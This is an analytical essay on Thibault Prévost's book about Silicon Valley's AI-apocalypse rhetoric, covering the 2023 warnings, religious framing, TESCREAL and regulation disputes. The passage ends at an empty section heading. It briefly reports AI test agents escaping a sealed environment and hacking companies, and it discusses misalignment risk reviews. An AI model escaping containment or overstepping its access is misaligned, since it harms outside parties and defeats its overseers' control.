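# Thibault Prévost's critique of Silicon Valley's AI apocalypse in "Les prophètes de l'IA"

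## The author, the book and the warnings it answers

*Les prophètes de l'IA* (2024) is a book by the French technology journalist Thibault Prévost. Its subtitle, *Pourquoi la Silicon Valley nous vend l'apocalypse*, means "why Silicon Valley is selling us the apocalypse". Prévost writes about warnings that reached the front pages in 2023, when some of the people who build or fund artificial intelligence said it might wipe out humanity. According to its publisher, the book attacks these warnings, arguing that AI cannot bring about the end of the world and that those who say it can are after power.

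### Prévost and Arrêt sur images

Prévost is a freelancer who had covered new technologies for various French media for ten years when the book came out. His publisher names only one of them, Arrêt sur images, a website that criticises the press and television. The journalist Daniel Schneidermann started it as a television programme in 1995 and took it online after the channel France 5 dropped it in 2007. The site takes no advertising and charges subscribers five euros a month. From Monday to Thursday, Schneidermann and Louisa Yousfi present a live morning show, *Le 7/8, la matinale d'ASI*, on current events and how the media manufacture them.

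Prévost's column there is called "Clic gauche", or "left click", a pun on the computer mouse and politics. He writes openly from the left. In *Tout le monde déteste l'algorithme* (2026), "everyone hates the algorithm", he welcomes the spread of protest against AI and data centres from the global South to the West, and urges the French left to take up the cause before the presidential election. He calls that cause "technocritique", the French tradition of political criticism of technology and industrial society. He also continues to write about the book's theme, most recently in a September 2026 column on press coverage of AI doom, *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all").

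Prévost is a media critic, trained to look at how a story gets into the news and whom it serves once it is there, whereas computer scientists who doubt that AI could destroy humanity usually start with what the machines can do. The book's French description also focuses on the media, saying that not a week goes by without one of the "prophets" delivering an oracle in the press.

### The book

Lux Éditeur, an independent publisher in Montréal, released the book on 3 October 2024 in its series "Futur proche" ("near future"). Lux gives the length as 216 pages, while a Swiss library's record lists 207. The book is available in paperback and as an ebook, which Barnes & Noble sells in the United States, and Lux offers it to foreign publishers through its rights list. Some readers see it as part of a wave of French books on the politics of Silicon Valley, as in *Au-delà de Thiel & Musk* (2025),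 on the blog Points d'ancrage.

Lux's French text mentions two names already in use for the prophets, "doomers" and "techno-oligarchs", before settling on Prévost's own. A doomer is someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity, and the word is often an insult. A techno-oligarch is a person whose technology fortune brings political power. Prévost puts both in one "congregation", though most people would not group them together. According to the blurb, it consists mostly of white men from the university and business elites, with degrees or posts from Stanford, Oxford, Harvard or MIT. It includes engineers, philosophers, company heads, investors and billionaires. The group is much wider than the signatories of the 2023 warnings, and membership does not seem to depend on whether someone fears AI or looks forward to it.

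Lux's English and French descriptions also differ on what the threat is, and a reader could accept either view without the other. In the English one, the tool itself is the "real threat to civil society and our freedoms". The French one instead presents the prophets as the threat, because of what they do with the public's belief in their power.

### The two warnings of 2023

Both descriptions are written for readers who remember 2023. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, then published an open letter dated 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if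 the laboratories did not agree quickly. They wanted the laboratories to use the time to write common safety rules, which outside experts would audit. They said other AI research could continue.

Their reasons included propaganda, job losses, machines that might one day outnumber and replace people, and the possible loss of control of civilisation.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter. One of the first was Yoshua Bengio, a Montréal computer scientist who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, also signed, as did the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Few of the famous signatories were building large models. One who was, Emad Mostaque, headed Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Several researchers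 at Google's laboratory DeepMind signed too. Elon Musk, another signatory, is harder to classify because he had co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018, and registered a competitor, xAI, in the same month as the letter.

The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the three laboratories with the most to lose from a pause, did not sign the letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in April that it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. The six months passed without a general halt.

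The second warning was far shorter, a 22-word statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no pause or law and did not explain how AI would cause extinction. The statement was deliberately brief, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told The New York Times that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message.

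This time people building the technology did sign, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with senior colleagues such as Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Many of the other signatories were academics. Bengio and Russell signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton joined them. Hinton had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, and at the start of that month it had become public that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Yann LeCun of Meta, the third winner of that award, signed neither text and thought the fears overblown.

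Lux's English summary of Prévost treats the two episodes as one, with the same people developing the software, growing richer from it, announcing that it could kill everyone and calling for a moratorium on research. That is roughly true of Mostaque, but not of most of the others. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei warned of extinction without asking anyone to stop, and most of the prominent people who did ask for a stop ran no AI company. The difference matters for judging motive, the subject of Prévost's subtitle. A chief executive who calls a product dangerous and keeps building it may well be advertising, but that motive is harder to attribute to Russell.

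### AGI, existential risk and eschatology

Neither text explained why a chatbot should make anyone think of extinction. The connection is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which the companies were already describing as their aim. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. There is no agreed test for AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it in terms of jobs, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

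AGI in this sense is still far less capable than the machine in Lux's French blurb, which is so intelligent that it becomes divine. Much of the hope and much of the fear depend on a further step from one to the other, which the British statistician I. J. Good set out in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, until human intelligence was far behind.

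An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in a 2002 paper. Because the harm must be permanent, a war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be one, even if it killed no one. With AI, the usual worry is that people will build a system more capable than themselves, with goals that do not quite match what they wanted, and will no longer be able to correct it or switch it off.

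Eschatology is a theological doctrine about the end of the world and what follows it. In the Christian version, Christ returns, the dead rise and God judges them, so the end is a disaster for some and a deliverance for others. The cataloguers of the Swiss library record seem to have read Prévost's title as eschatological, since they filed the book under "Fin du monde" ("end of the world") as well as under artificial intelligence.

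Existential risk and eschatology are easy to confuse because both concern the end of the world. An existential risk may or may not happen, and people who speak of one usually want to make it less likely, whereas believers in an eschatology think they know what is coming. A warning about AI can therefore be wrong, exaggerated or convenient for the person giving it without being eschatology, and Prévost needs more than the word "extinction" to show that it is.

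### Prévost's claims

According to Lux's descriptions, Prévost believes that the AI industry has adopted religious language, in which a godlike machine will soon either save humanity or destroy it. He treats this as a sales pitch. Where the industry once offered progress, start-ups now offer investors the imminent end of time. He denies that AI can bring about such an end, but thinks it endangers civil society and people's freedoms. In his account, the prophets of AI want the public to believe they are all-powerful so that they can impose authoritarian and capitalist power.

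## The claim that talk of AI apocalypse is religion and marketing

Put as an argument, Prévost's case has four premises:

1. The people who warn that AI may end the world are also selling it.
2. The warning helps them, because it makes the product look powerful, attracts investors and gives its makers a say over regulation.
3. Their story has a religious form, with prophets, a godlike machine, salvation and damnation.
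4. The technology cannot in fact end the world.

He concludes that talk of an AI apocalypse works as marketing and ideology.

Prévost's argument depends mostly on the claim that AI cannot end the world. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from warning people about house fires, but the danger is real. Lux's English summary of Prévost presents a choice between "extreme marketing" and "a real threat to humanity", though a warning could easily be marketing and also describe a real threat.

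Calling talk of AI apocalypse both religion and marketing also creates a tension, because believers mean what they say and advertisers may not. The same summary calls the techno-oligarchs "child kings" who are "playing messiah", which sounds like a performance. If they do believe what they preach, the charge has to be that their talk sells AI whatever they intend. That charge is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on knowing their motives, but it is also milder.

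### Who warns and who sells

Prévost cites as an example the warnings of 2023, including one signed by the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, made a similar complaint in the magazine Noema. He says the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are the people building it, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*

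The people selling AI may well be the loudest of those warning of an apocalypse, but they would be even if they were a small minority, because reporters quote the chief executives of famous companies more often than they quote professors. Bengio and Russell, for instance, gave similar warnings without having a chatbot to sell.

The idea is also much older than the companies. In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper that machines would one day rule over people, and proposed destroying every machine. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people might be too slow to stop a machine once it had started, so they had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. This history doesn't prove the fear correct. Prévost could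 reply that the industry took over an old story because it was useful, and that may explain why the story became so prominent in 2023, but it doesn't explain why Turing believed it.

In November 2026 *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The party has its own interests, and international rules that slowed the leading American laboratories might suit it. But that motive is roughly the opposite of the one Prévost describes, since a party journal has no reason to help OpenAI raise money.

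### What a warning is worth to a company

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay to describe criticism that accepts and spreads exaggerated claims about a technology. Such a critic agrees with a company that its product will change everything and disputes only whether the change will be good. One of Vinsel's targets was the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, whose makers assumed that social media companies could steer people's behaviour about as well as they told advertisers they could.

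Vinsel was writing mostly about outsiders, such as academics and journalists. In Prévost's account, the sellers frighten the public themselves. Their pitch is that a machine that could end civilisation must be very capable, and therefore worth investing in. This works only on investors who believe the machine will be powerful but don't take the threat of extinction seriously, because those who did would expect to lose their money.

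The evidence about regulation is firmer. On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the statement on extinction came out, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Licences favour companies that can afford lawyers and safety tests, and Altman was advising on rules for his own product. But he also asked the senators to spare start-ups and open-source projects, which someone trying to shut out competitors would be unlikely to do.

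Even if the warnings have helped the companies in all these ways, a belief can benefit its holder and still be true and sincere. The companies' profits are not evidence that their executives are insincere, though documents in which the executives privately laughed at the danger would be.

Warnings can also hurt the companies. Claims Journal reported that on 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite the company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

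The suit is weak evidence of what Altman or Amodei expected to gain from their warnings in 2023, since they would not have planned for those warnings to be used in a lawsuit. But executives who warned only to advertise now have a good reason to stop, so the marketing explanation will look weaker if the warnings continue.

### The religious form

In its French description of Prévost's book, Lux says that eccentric spiritualities have always thrived in Silicon Valley and calls "metamorphosis" the industry's new product.

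Scholars of religion noticed the resemblance long before ChatGPT. Robert Geraci, in his article *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) and a later book of the same name, compared ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses with popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In both he found people who feel trapped in a corrupt world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and look forward to living there in better bodies. In the ancient texts God provides those bodies, while Moravec and Kurzweil expected people to move their minds into machines. Geraci also thought that such books helped robotics and AI win prestige and research money, well before OpenAI existed. But he was writing mainly about the promise of immortality, and Prévost needs to show that the threats are religious too.

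More recent examples follow the same pattern. In Associated Press reporting summarized by Particle.news' *Silicon Valley’s AI Rhetoric Turns Overtly Religious*, Altman speaks of "magic intelligence in the sky". He was describing OpenAI's product to the Financial Times in November 2023, while hoping for more money from Microsoft, so the phrase is a strong example of religious salesmanship for Prévost's case. However, it is a promise and contains no threat. Kurzweil, also an optimist, eventually said "yes" when a reporter asked whether AI was his religion, according to Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*. Hinton, who does warn about AI, calls it "godlike".

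The investor Peter Thiel goes furthest and lectures on the Antichrist. But his Antichrist would take power by promising to protect people from dangers such as AI, so one of the most openly religious speakers in Silicon Valley is arguing against the people who warn about AI. The two warnings of 2023 used no religious language.

In *Prophetic memory*, the fullest recent comparison of AI talk with religious prophecy, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) read AI leaders' posts, books and interviews alongside the Hebrew Bible, whose prophets offered people living through war and exile both a warning and a way to survive. They find the same mixture of doom and rescue in talk about AI, and they accept the common view among critics that such talk attracts investment.

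They disagree with Prévost about motive. They think the speakers imitate the prophets "consciously or not", drawing on patterns that people in a culture pass down without noticing. Someone who follows a pattern unknowingly is not using it as a sales technique. Their group of prophets also includes scholars and journalists, so it doesn't fit the claim that the people who warn about AI are the people who sell it. The article opens, for example, with a dark passage from the historian Harari.

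The likeness to religion is open to question. Lagerkvist and colleagues take their definition of an apocalypse from the biblical scholar John Collins, who says it involves a revelation to a human being from a divine or transcendent source. Researchers who warn about AI do not claim to have had such a revelation. They point to experiments and trends, which other people can check and dispute.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) divides the religious pattern into six steps: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the rescuer is the researcher who solves the alignment problem, which is how to make a superhuman machine share human values. This detail helps Prévost's case more than the talk of gods does. It makes the companies the saviours, because in this story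 only the people building the dangerous machine can protect everyone else from it. A government that believed this would hesitate to stop them.

Thelot infers from the resemblance that the warnings deserve less attention from policymakers and are more interesting as signs of "repressed ancient anxieties". This does not follow, because a story can have six familiar steps and still describe a real danger. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, and asteroids do hit the Earth.

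Thelot also points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected the world to end. The list is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who names a year, but it is poor evidence that the world will never end, because people can only compile such a list if the world has survived.

### Whether AI could end the world

The statement that AI "cannot bring about the end of time" comes from a publisher's summary, which is too short to defend it. Some French critics present it as settled science. Clément Pouré, for example, writes in *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026) that research has tirelessly refuted the idea of an AI powerful enough to endanger human existence. His article appeared in NVO, a magazine linked to the CGT, one of France's largest trade unions.

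The research is less reassuring than that. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models' capabilities and dangers, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. The report claimed that, as of July 2026, the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

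This gives Prévost some support, since a sceptical outside reviewer's best guess is that these models are not about to cause a catastrophe. But if they are safe mainly because they are weak, there is less reason to expect stronger models to be safe.

AI models have become much stronger since the book came out in October 2024. By METR's measurements, the best models then could finish software tasks that take a skilled person well under an hour. Today's best models often finish tasks that take a day or more. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, the best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

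An incident from July 2026 bears more directly on the fear that AI could kill people than its ability to prove theorems does. According to Rob Grams's article *L'IA va-t-elle vraiment « tous nous tuer » ?* (Frustration Magazine, 2026), OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that act on their own to complete a task, in what should have been a sealed environment. The agents got onto the internet and hacked several companies. Grams, who writes for a radical left magazine and has no liking for the industry, treats this as a real sign of a technology escaping its makers' control, but insists that it is still a long way from the end of humanity.

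Prévost is right that nobody has shown AI will destroy humanity, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that it never will. But his argument supports only the claim that today's AI cannot end the world. That is not enough to conclude that talk of AI apocalypse is religion and marketing, because the people who warned in 2023 were mostly worried about systems that did not exist yet.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

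In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to him, Anthropic understands the stakes but is racing to be first because it trusts nobody else to act responsibly. He called this a hubristic bet that no private company should be making.

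The French media soon covered the thread widely. The citizen-journalism site AgoraVox asked in the headline of *Intelligence Artificielle* (2026) at what probability of human extinction Frankenstein would stop. Grams complained in Frustration Magazine that Coxon had not said why or how AI would kill anyone. He was interested instead in the race, which he compared to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each gains by going ahead.

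Other writers suspected a plot. A contributor to Atlantico's *Operation IApocalypse* (2026) suggested that the post had spread suspiciously well. A day later Fabrice Epelboin, a specialist in the politics of social media, raised the possibility of a carefully organised campaign in Atlantico's *L’alerte Coxon décodée, manipulation médiatique et enjeux géopolitiques de l’IA* (2026). He thought it was presumably meant to influence regulation and protect the closed models of the American giants from open-source Chinese ones, which anyone can download. Atlantico leans to the right, so the suspicion that fear of AI serves the industry is not confined to Prévost's side of French politics. The site also drew readers with that fear, as one of its most-read articles at the time was about a 10% chance that AI would eliminate everyone on the planet.

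Prévost responded with the column *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, whose subtitle describes it as the "anatomy of a journalistic failure". Its summary lists a hack by a "civilisation" of machines, the apocalyptic prophecy of a "whistleblower" from OpenAI and Anthropic, and probabilities of extinction. It describes the week as another great moment of media panic, to the industry's delight. The summary does not name the whistleblower, a word Prévost himself puts in quotation marks, but Coxon is the obvious candidate.

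A warning from someone who has quit fits the marketing account badly if marketing means that the speaker is trying to sell something. Coxon gave up his job and publicly accused his employer of recklessness. Former employees of AI companies may still own shares, so they may still have a financial interest, but accusing the company of hubris is an odd way to raise the value of those shares. Epelboin's suspicion does not settle the matter either, because a campaign could have amplified a sincere post.

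Coxon's thread is also testimony about what the people who build AI privately believe, which Prévost's critics and defenders dispute. If he is right that they sincerely expect danger, they are not merely pretending. One former employee cannot speak for a whole industry, and colleagues can talk each other into beliefs. But group persuasion would support Prévost's claim that the talk is religion and weaken his claim that it is marketing.

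If the charge is only that the warning has useful effects, Coxon fits much better. Readers who knew nothing of Anthropic learned that its own staff think it may be building something powerful enough to kill them, and the company did not pay for the publicity. This is close to criti-hype spread by reporters, and a media critic is well placed to make that charge. According to the summary of his column, Prévost blames the press for the panic and says the industry enjoyed it. The summary includes no accusation that the whistleblower was working for anyone.

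Journalists who printed the forecast without asking how AI would kill people, or where the percentages came from, deserve some of that blame, but their failure has no bearing on whether Coxon was right. It is also doubtful that the industry was delighted, because along with the forecast came Coxon's complaint that a private company should not be taking this risk at all. On that point Coxon is close to Prévost, who does not want technology companies to hold such power either.

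## The claim that doomers and boosters share one ideology

Coxon distrusts the AI companies about as much as Prévost does, but he is a doomer because he fears that AI will kill everyone. Lux gives "doomers" as another name for Prévost's prophets. The prophets also include boosters, who expect great benefits from advanced AI and want it built fast.

Most people see doomers and boosters as opposing sides. Mudd (2026), in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, describes a Silicon Valley utopia and an incomprehensible disaster as two "incompatible visions" of the future. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, criticise both extreme optimism and extreme pessimism without merging them, but say they take long-term risks seriously. Prévost's claim that the two sides share one ideology is stronger, and it needs evidence that they have something important in common.

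### Shared history, money and assumptions

In Lux's French description, Prévost's prophets share a story and an elite background. The description does not mention who paid for their work or where their ideas came from, which is the strongest evidence that doomers and boosters belong to one camp.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known doomer, began as a booster. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build a superhuman AI, and only later decided that such a machine would probably kill everyone. Peter Thiel gave the institute money, and the founders of DeepMind met him through its 2010 conference. He became one of their first investors. Altman has named Yudkowsky as a major reason for his interest in superintelligence, as the philosopher Émile Torres points out in the Truthdig article *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*.

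Later funders also backed both the warnings and the companies. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, and led Anthropic's first large investment round. The two sides also share workplaces. Baba Aissa (2026) writes in *Ils prédisent l'apocalypse par l'IA, c'est quoi les AI doomers ?* that "doomer" began as an internet meme and now describes a school of thought with followers inside the largest AI laboratories.

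All this explains why doomers and boosters use the same vocabulary and often know each other, but it doesn't show that they still want the same thing. Yudkowsky changed his mind about the question that divides them, whether anyone should build superintelligent AI.

Doomers and boosters don't share every assumption either. The investor Marc Andreessen, one of the most prominent boosters, expects AI to be decisive, transforming medicine, work and war. But in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that AI would no more come alive than a toaster, which is far from the godlike machine in Lux's description.

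The charge that both sides would leave superintelligence to a small technical elite fits Altman and Amodei well, because their companies are that elite, but it fits many doomers poorly. The stated mission of the podcast Doom Debates, for example, is to raise "mainstream awareness" of imminent extinction, which conflicts with leaving the matter to experts.

Prévost accuses the prophets of authoritarianism, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody should build superintelligence, is a better example for his case. According to Le Grand Continent, a French journal of geopolitics, Yampolskiy favours working with China on AI safety even if that means acknowledging the Communist Party's control over its population. The journal adds that the figurehead of the Dark Enlightenment, a movement hostile to democracy, shared Yampolskiy's argument online, but this is weak evidence because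 Yampolskiy doesn't choose who reposts him.

### TESCREAL

The best-known version of the one-camp claim comes from Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's team on AI ethics. In *The TESCREAL bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they argue that seven overlapping ideologies lie behind the pursuit of AGI. The acronym is made from their initials, with two letters for effective altruism and one for each of the others:

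- Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example with much longer lives or new senses.
- Extropianism, the belief that people should settle space and create or become many kinds of "posthuman" minds.
- Singularitarianism, the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, which Brennan treats as nearly a synonym of extropianism.
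- Rationalism, here meaning the internet community around LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to teach clearer thinking.
- Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, using evidence and calculation.
- Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then.

Gebru and Torres start with eugenics. In what they call the first wave, the eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and many governments sterilised people by force. In the second wave, where they place transhumanism, biotechnology offered a way to redesign people directly, without waiting generations for selective breeding to work. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British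 Eugenics Society two years later.

From there they trace people and ideas through the extropian groups of the 1990s to the later movements, which see AGI either as the tool that will build the posthuman utopia or as the superior being itself. They conclude that the race for AGI continues the eugenic ideal of replacing inferior beings with better ones, while harming poor and marginalised people. They also make a separate engineering argument for building narrow systems instead. Engineers test a product against its intended use, and a machine meant to do everything has no defined use to test.

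The engineering argument is more persuasive than the one about the movement's origins. A movement's origins can explain why its members overlook certain victims, but they cannot show that the members' present beliefs are false or even eugenic. Huxley also helped found the World Wildlife Fund, and few people would call wildlife conservation eugenic for that reason.

Lux's descriptions of Prévost don't mention the acronym or eugenics. Like Gebru and Torres, he appears from these descriptions to treat philosophers, engineers and investors as one movement with a religious view of AI, but he emphasizes publicity and the pursuit of power.

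Torres claims in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that nobody can understand the split between boosters and doomers without knowing their common origins in the TESCREAL bundle. Andreessen, a booster, called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, though this may have been a joke at the critics' expense.

In a Truthdig essay on eschatology, Torres distinguishes the belief that digital beings will inevitably replace biological ones from the belief that this would be good, two ideas that are easy to confuse. Google co-founder Larry Page seems to hold both, calling digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. So does the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who says people should embrace their succession by AI.

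Torres also finds part of this outlook in Yudkowsky. In a podcast interview, Yudkowsky said he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. He added that nobody faces that choice now. Torres infers that Yudkowsky would apparently be content to press a button that killed everyone if something better replaced them.

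Most people would find Yudkowsky's answer horrifying, and it shows that he shares a value with Page, since both can imagine a good future without humans. But Yudkowsky thinks the machines companies are trying to build would be nothing like the ones in his example, so he wants to stop the companies. He also can't think replacement is inevitable, or he would have no reason to campaign against it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a better example of one person holding both views. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people that AI might destroy humanity. In the May 2026 podcast *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?*, from The Most Interesting Thing in AI, he explained why he thinks people should keep building AI even at the risk of annihilation.

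James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, attacked the acronym TESCREAL in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. He objected that Gebru and Torres group together movements that disagree with each other, then hold the faults of one member against all the rest. Hughes is a good counterexample, since he wants enhancement technologies to be under democratic control and available to everyone.

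Brennan makes a similar complaint in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* and asks whether the label tells us anything at all. A label for a loose family can still be useful, as "the left" is, but nobody would infer one socialist's view of nuclear power from another's. In an interview for the magazine Mindplex, the writer R. U. Sirius, a longtime associate of transhumanism, asked Torres whether many people believe the whole bundle. The claim that doomers and boosters form one camp needs an answer to that question, which biographies of a few famous men don't provide.

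### Effective altruism and longtermism

Two of the seven ideologies matter most to the dispute about extinction. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded effective altruism around 2010. Its basic idea is that donors should prefer a charity that can save ten lives to one that would save only one with the same money. According to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile article in the journal Radical Philosophy, the movement originally worked on global poverty and the treatment of animals in factory farms, and groups connected with it came to direct more than $400 million a year.

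Longtermism came later, and many effective altruists don't accept it. Its supporters often reason with expected values, multiplying the size of a benefit by the probability of getting it. Suppose a donor with $1 million could either save 200 lives with malaria nets, at $5,000 per life, or fund AI safety research that lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the research would save 8,000 lives on average. If a trillion more people would live in the future as long as humanity survives, it would save about a million.

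The research is by far the better choice in this example, and it would still be better without counting the trillion future people. A donor who cares only about people alive today should still prefer saving 8,000 lives to saving 200. So someone can worry about extinction without being a longtermist, and many do. Coxon was talking about the end of this decade, when most of the victims would be people who are alive now.

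Longtermism changes the result when the probability is much smaller. If the research lowers the risk by only one in a billion, it saves eight present lives on average, far fewer than the nets. With a trillion future people included, it saves about a thousand, again more than the nets. But nobody can tell whether a grant changes the risk by one in a million, one in a billion or not at all. It might even increase the risk, as some people think early safety research did by attracting talent and money to AI.

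Lux's descriptions mention neither movement, nor any objection by Prévost to expected values, but his general complaint about power applies to expected-value calculations. A large enough future population can make almost any sacrifice today look worthwhile, and the present people who would bear it have no say in the calculation. That is a good reason to keep such calculations away from anyone with unchecked authority. It is a weaker objection to a donor choosing between two charities, and it does not apply to the case for preventing extinction that counts only people alive today.

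### What each side wants from the law

Doomers and boosters can share an assumption about how powerful AI will be and still disagree about what to do. The laws they ask for are the clearest way to compare their aims.

In October 2023 Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a long list of beliefs favouring markets and growth. He wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented was "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk", sustainability and tech ethics among the ideas behind what he called a campaign to demoralise society. A government that agreed with him would barely regulate AI developers.

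Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares asked for the opposite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers train modern AI rather than design its inner workings, and so cannot choose what it will want. In their view, a superintelligence whose goals were slightly wrong would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people would get no second chance. They therefore want an international treaty to stop the work everywhere. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that countries should be ready to bomb a data centre that breaks the rules.

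No law could satisfy both positions. A treaty like this would destroy much of the value of Andreessen's investments and restrict companies far more than any proposal Lux attributes to Prévost. It doesn't serve the same interests as the manifesto, even if one thinks the intrusive policing it would need makes it dangerous.

Prévost's grouping is more convincing for the people in between, who say AI might cause extinction and build it anyway. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Andreessen's firm opposed it, and so did OpenAI, though Altman had signed the statement on extinction the year before. Anthropic said, after winning amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill four days before Prévost's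 book came out.

*Effective obfuscation*, published in the newsletter Citation Needed, offers an explanation for such alliances that doesn't require a shared ideology. It treats effective altruism and effective accelerationism, a booster movement, as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's old impulses. If that is right, OpenAI and Andreessen were on the same side because they had similar business interests, and tracing their ideas to Huxley explains very little. This explanation would fit Prévost's marketing argument better than TESCREAL does, but it applies only to people with a commercial interest.

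Since then the industry has spent heavily on both sides of the American political fight over AI regulation. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political action committees with more than $100 million to spend against strict state regulation of AI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

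People rarely spend this much fighting their own side. Prévost could answer that this is a quarrel within one elite, since AI money funds both groups and neither wants to halt development. That describes the donors fairly, but it leaves out Yudkowsky and Soares, who do want a halt, and it makes the disagreement over regulation sound smaller than the donors evidently think it is.

A lawsuit from September 2026 suggests otherwise. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for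 one.

If the subscribers can prove an agreement, they will show that rivals coordinated on something important, which fits the claim of a shared ideology. Similar public statements are not enough, because the US Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that competitors who behave alike may each have their own reasons and have not necessarily conspired. Even a proven agreement would only bind four companies to go slower. Andreessen thinks going slower would cause deaths, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a slowdown by four companies would not save lives.

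## The claim that extinction talk hides present harms, and how the book was received

Andreessen and Yudkowsky are arguing mainly about machines that do not exist yet. Prévost is more worried about the ones already in use.

### The harms Prévost names

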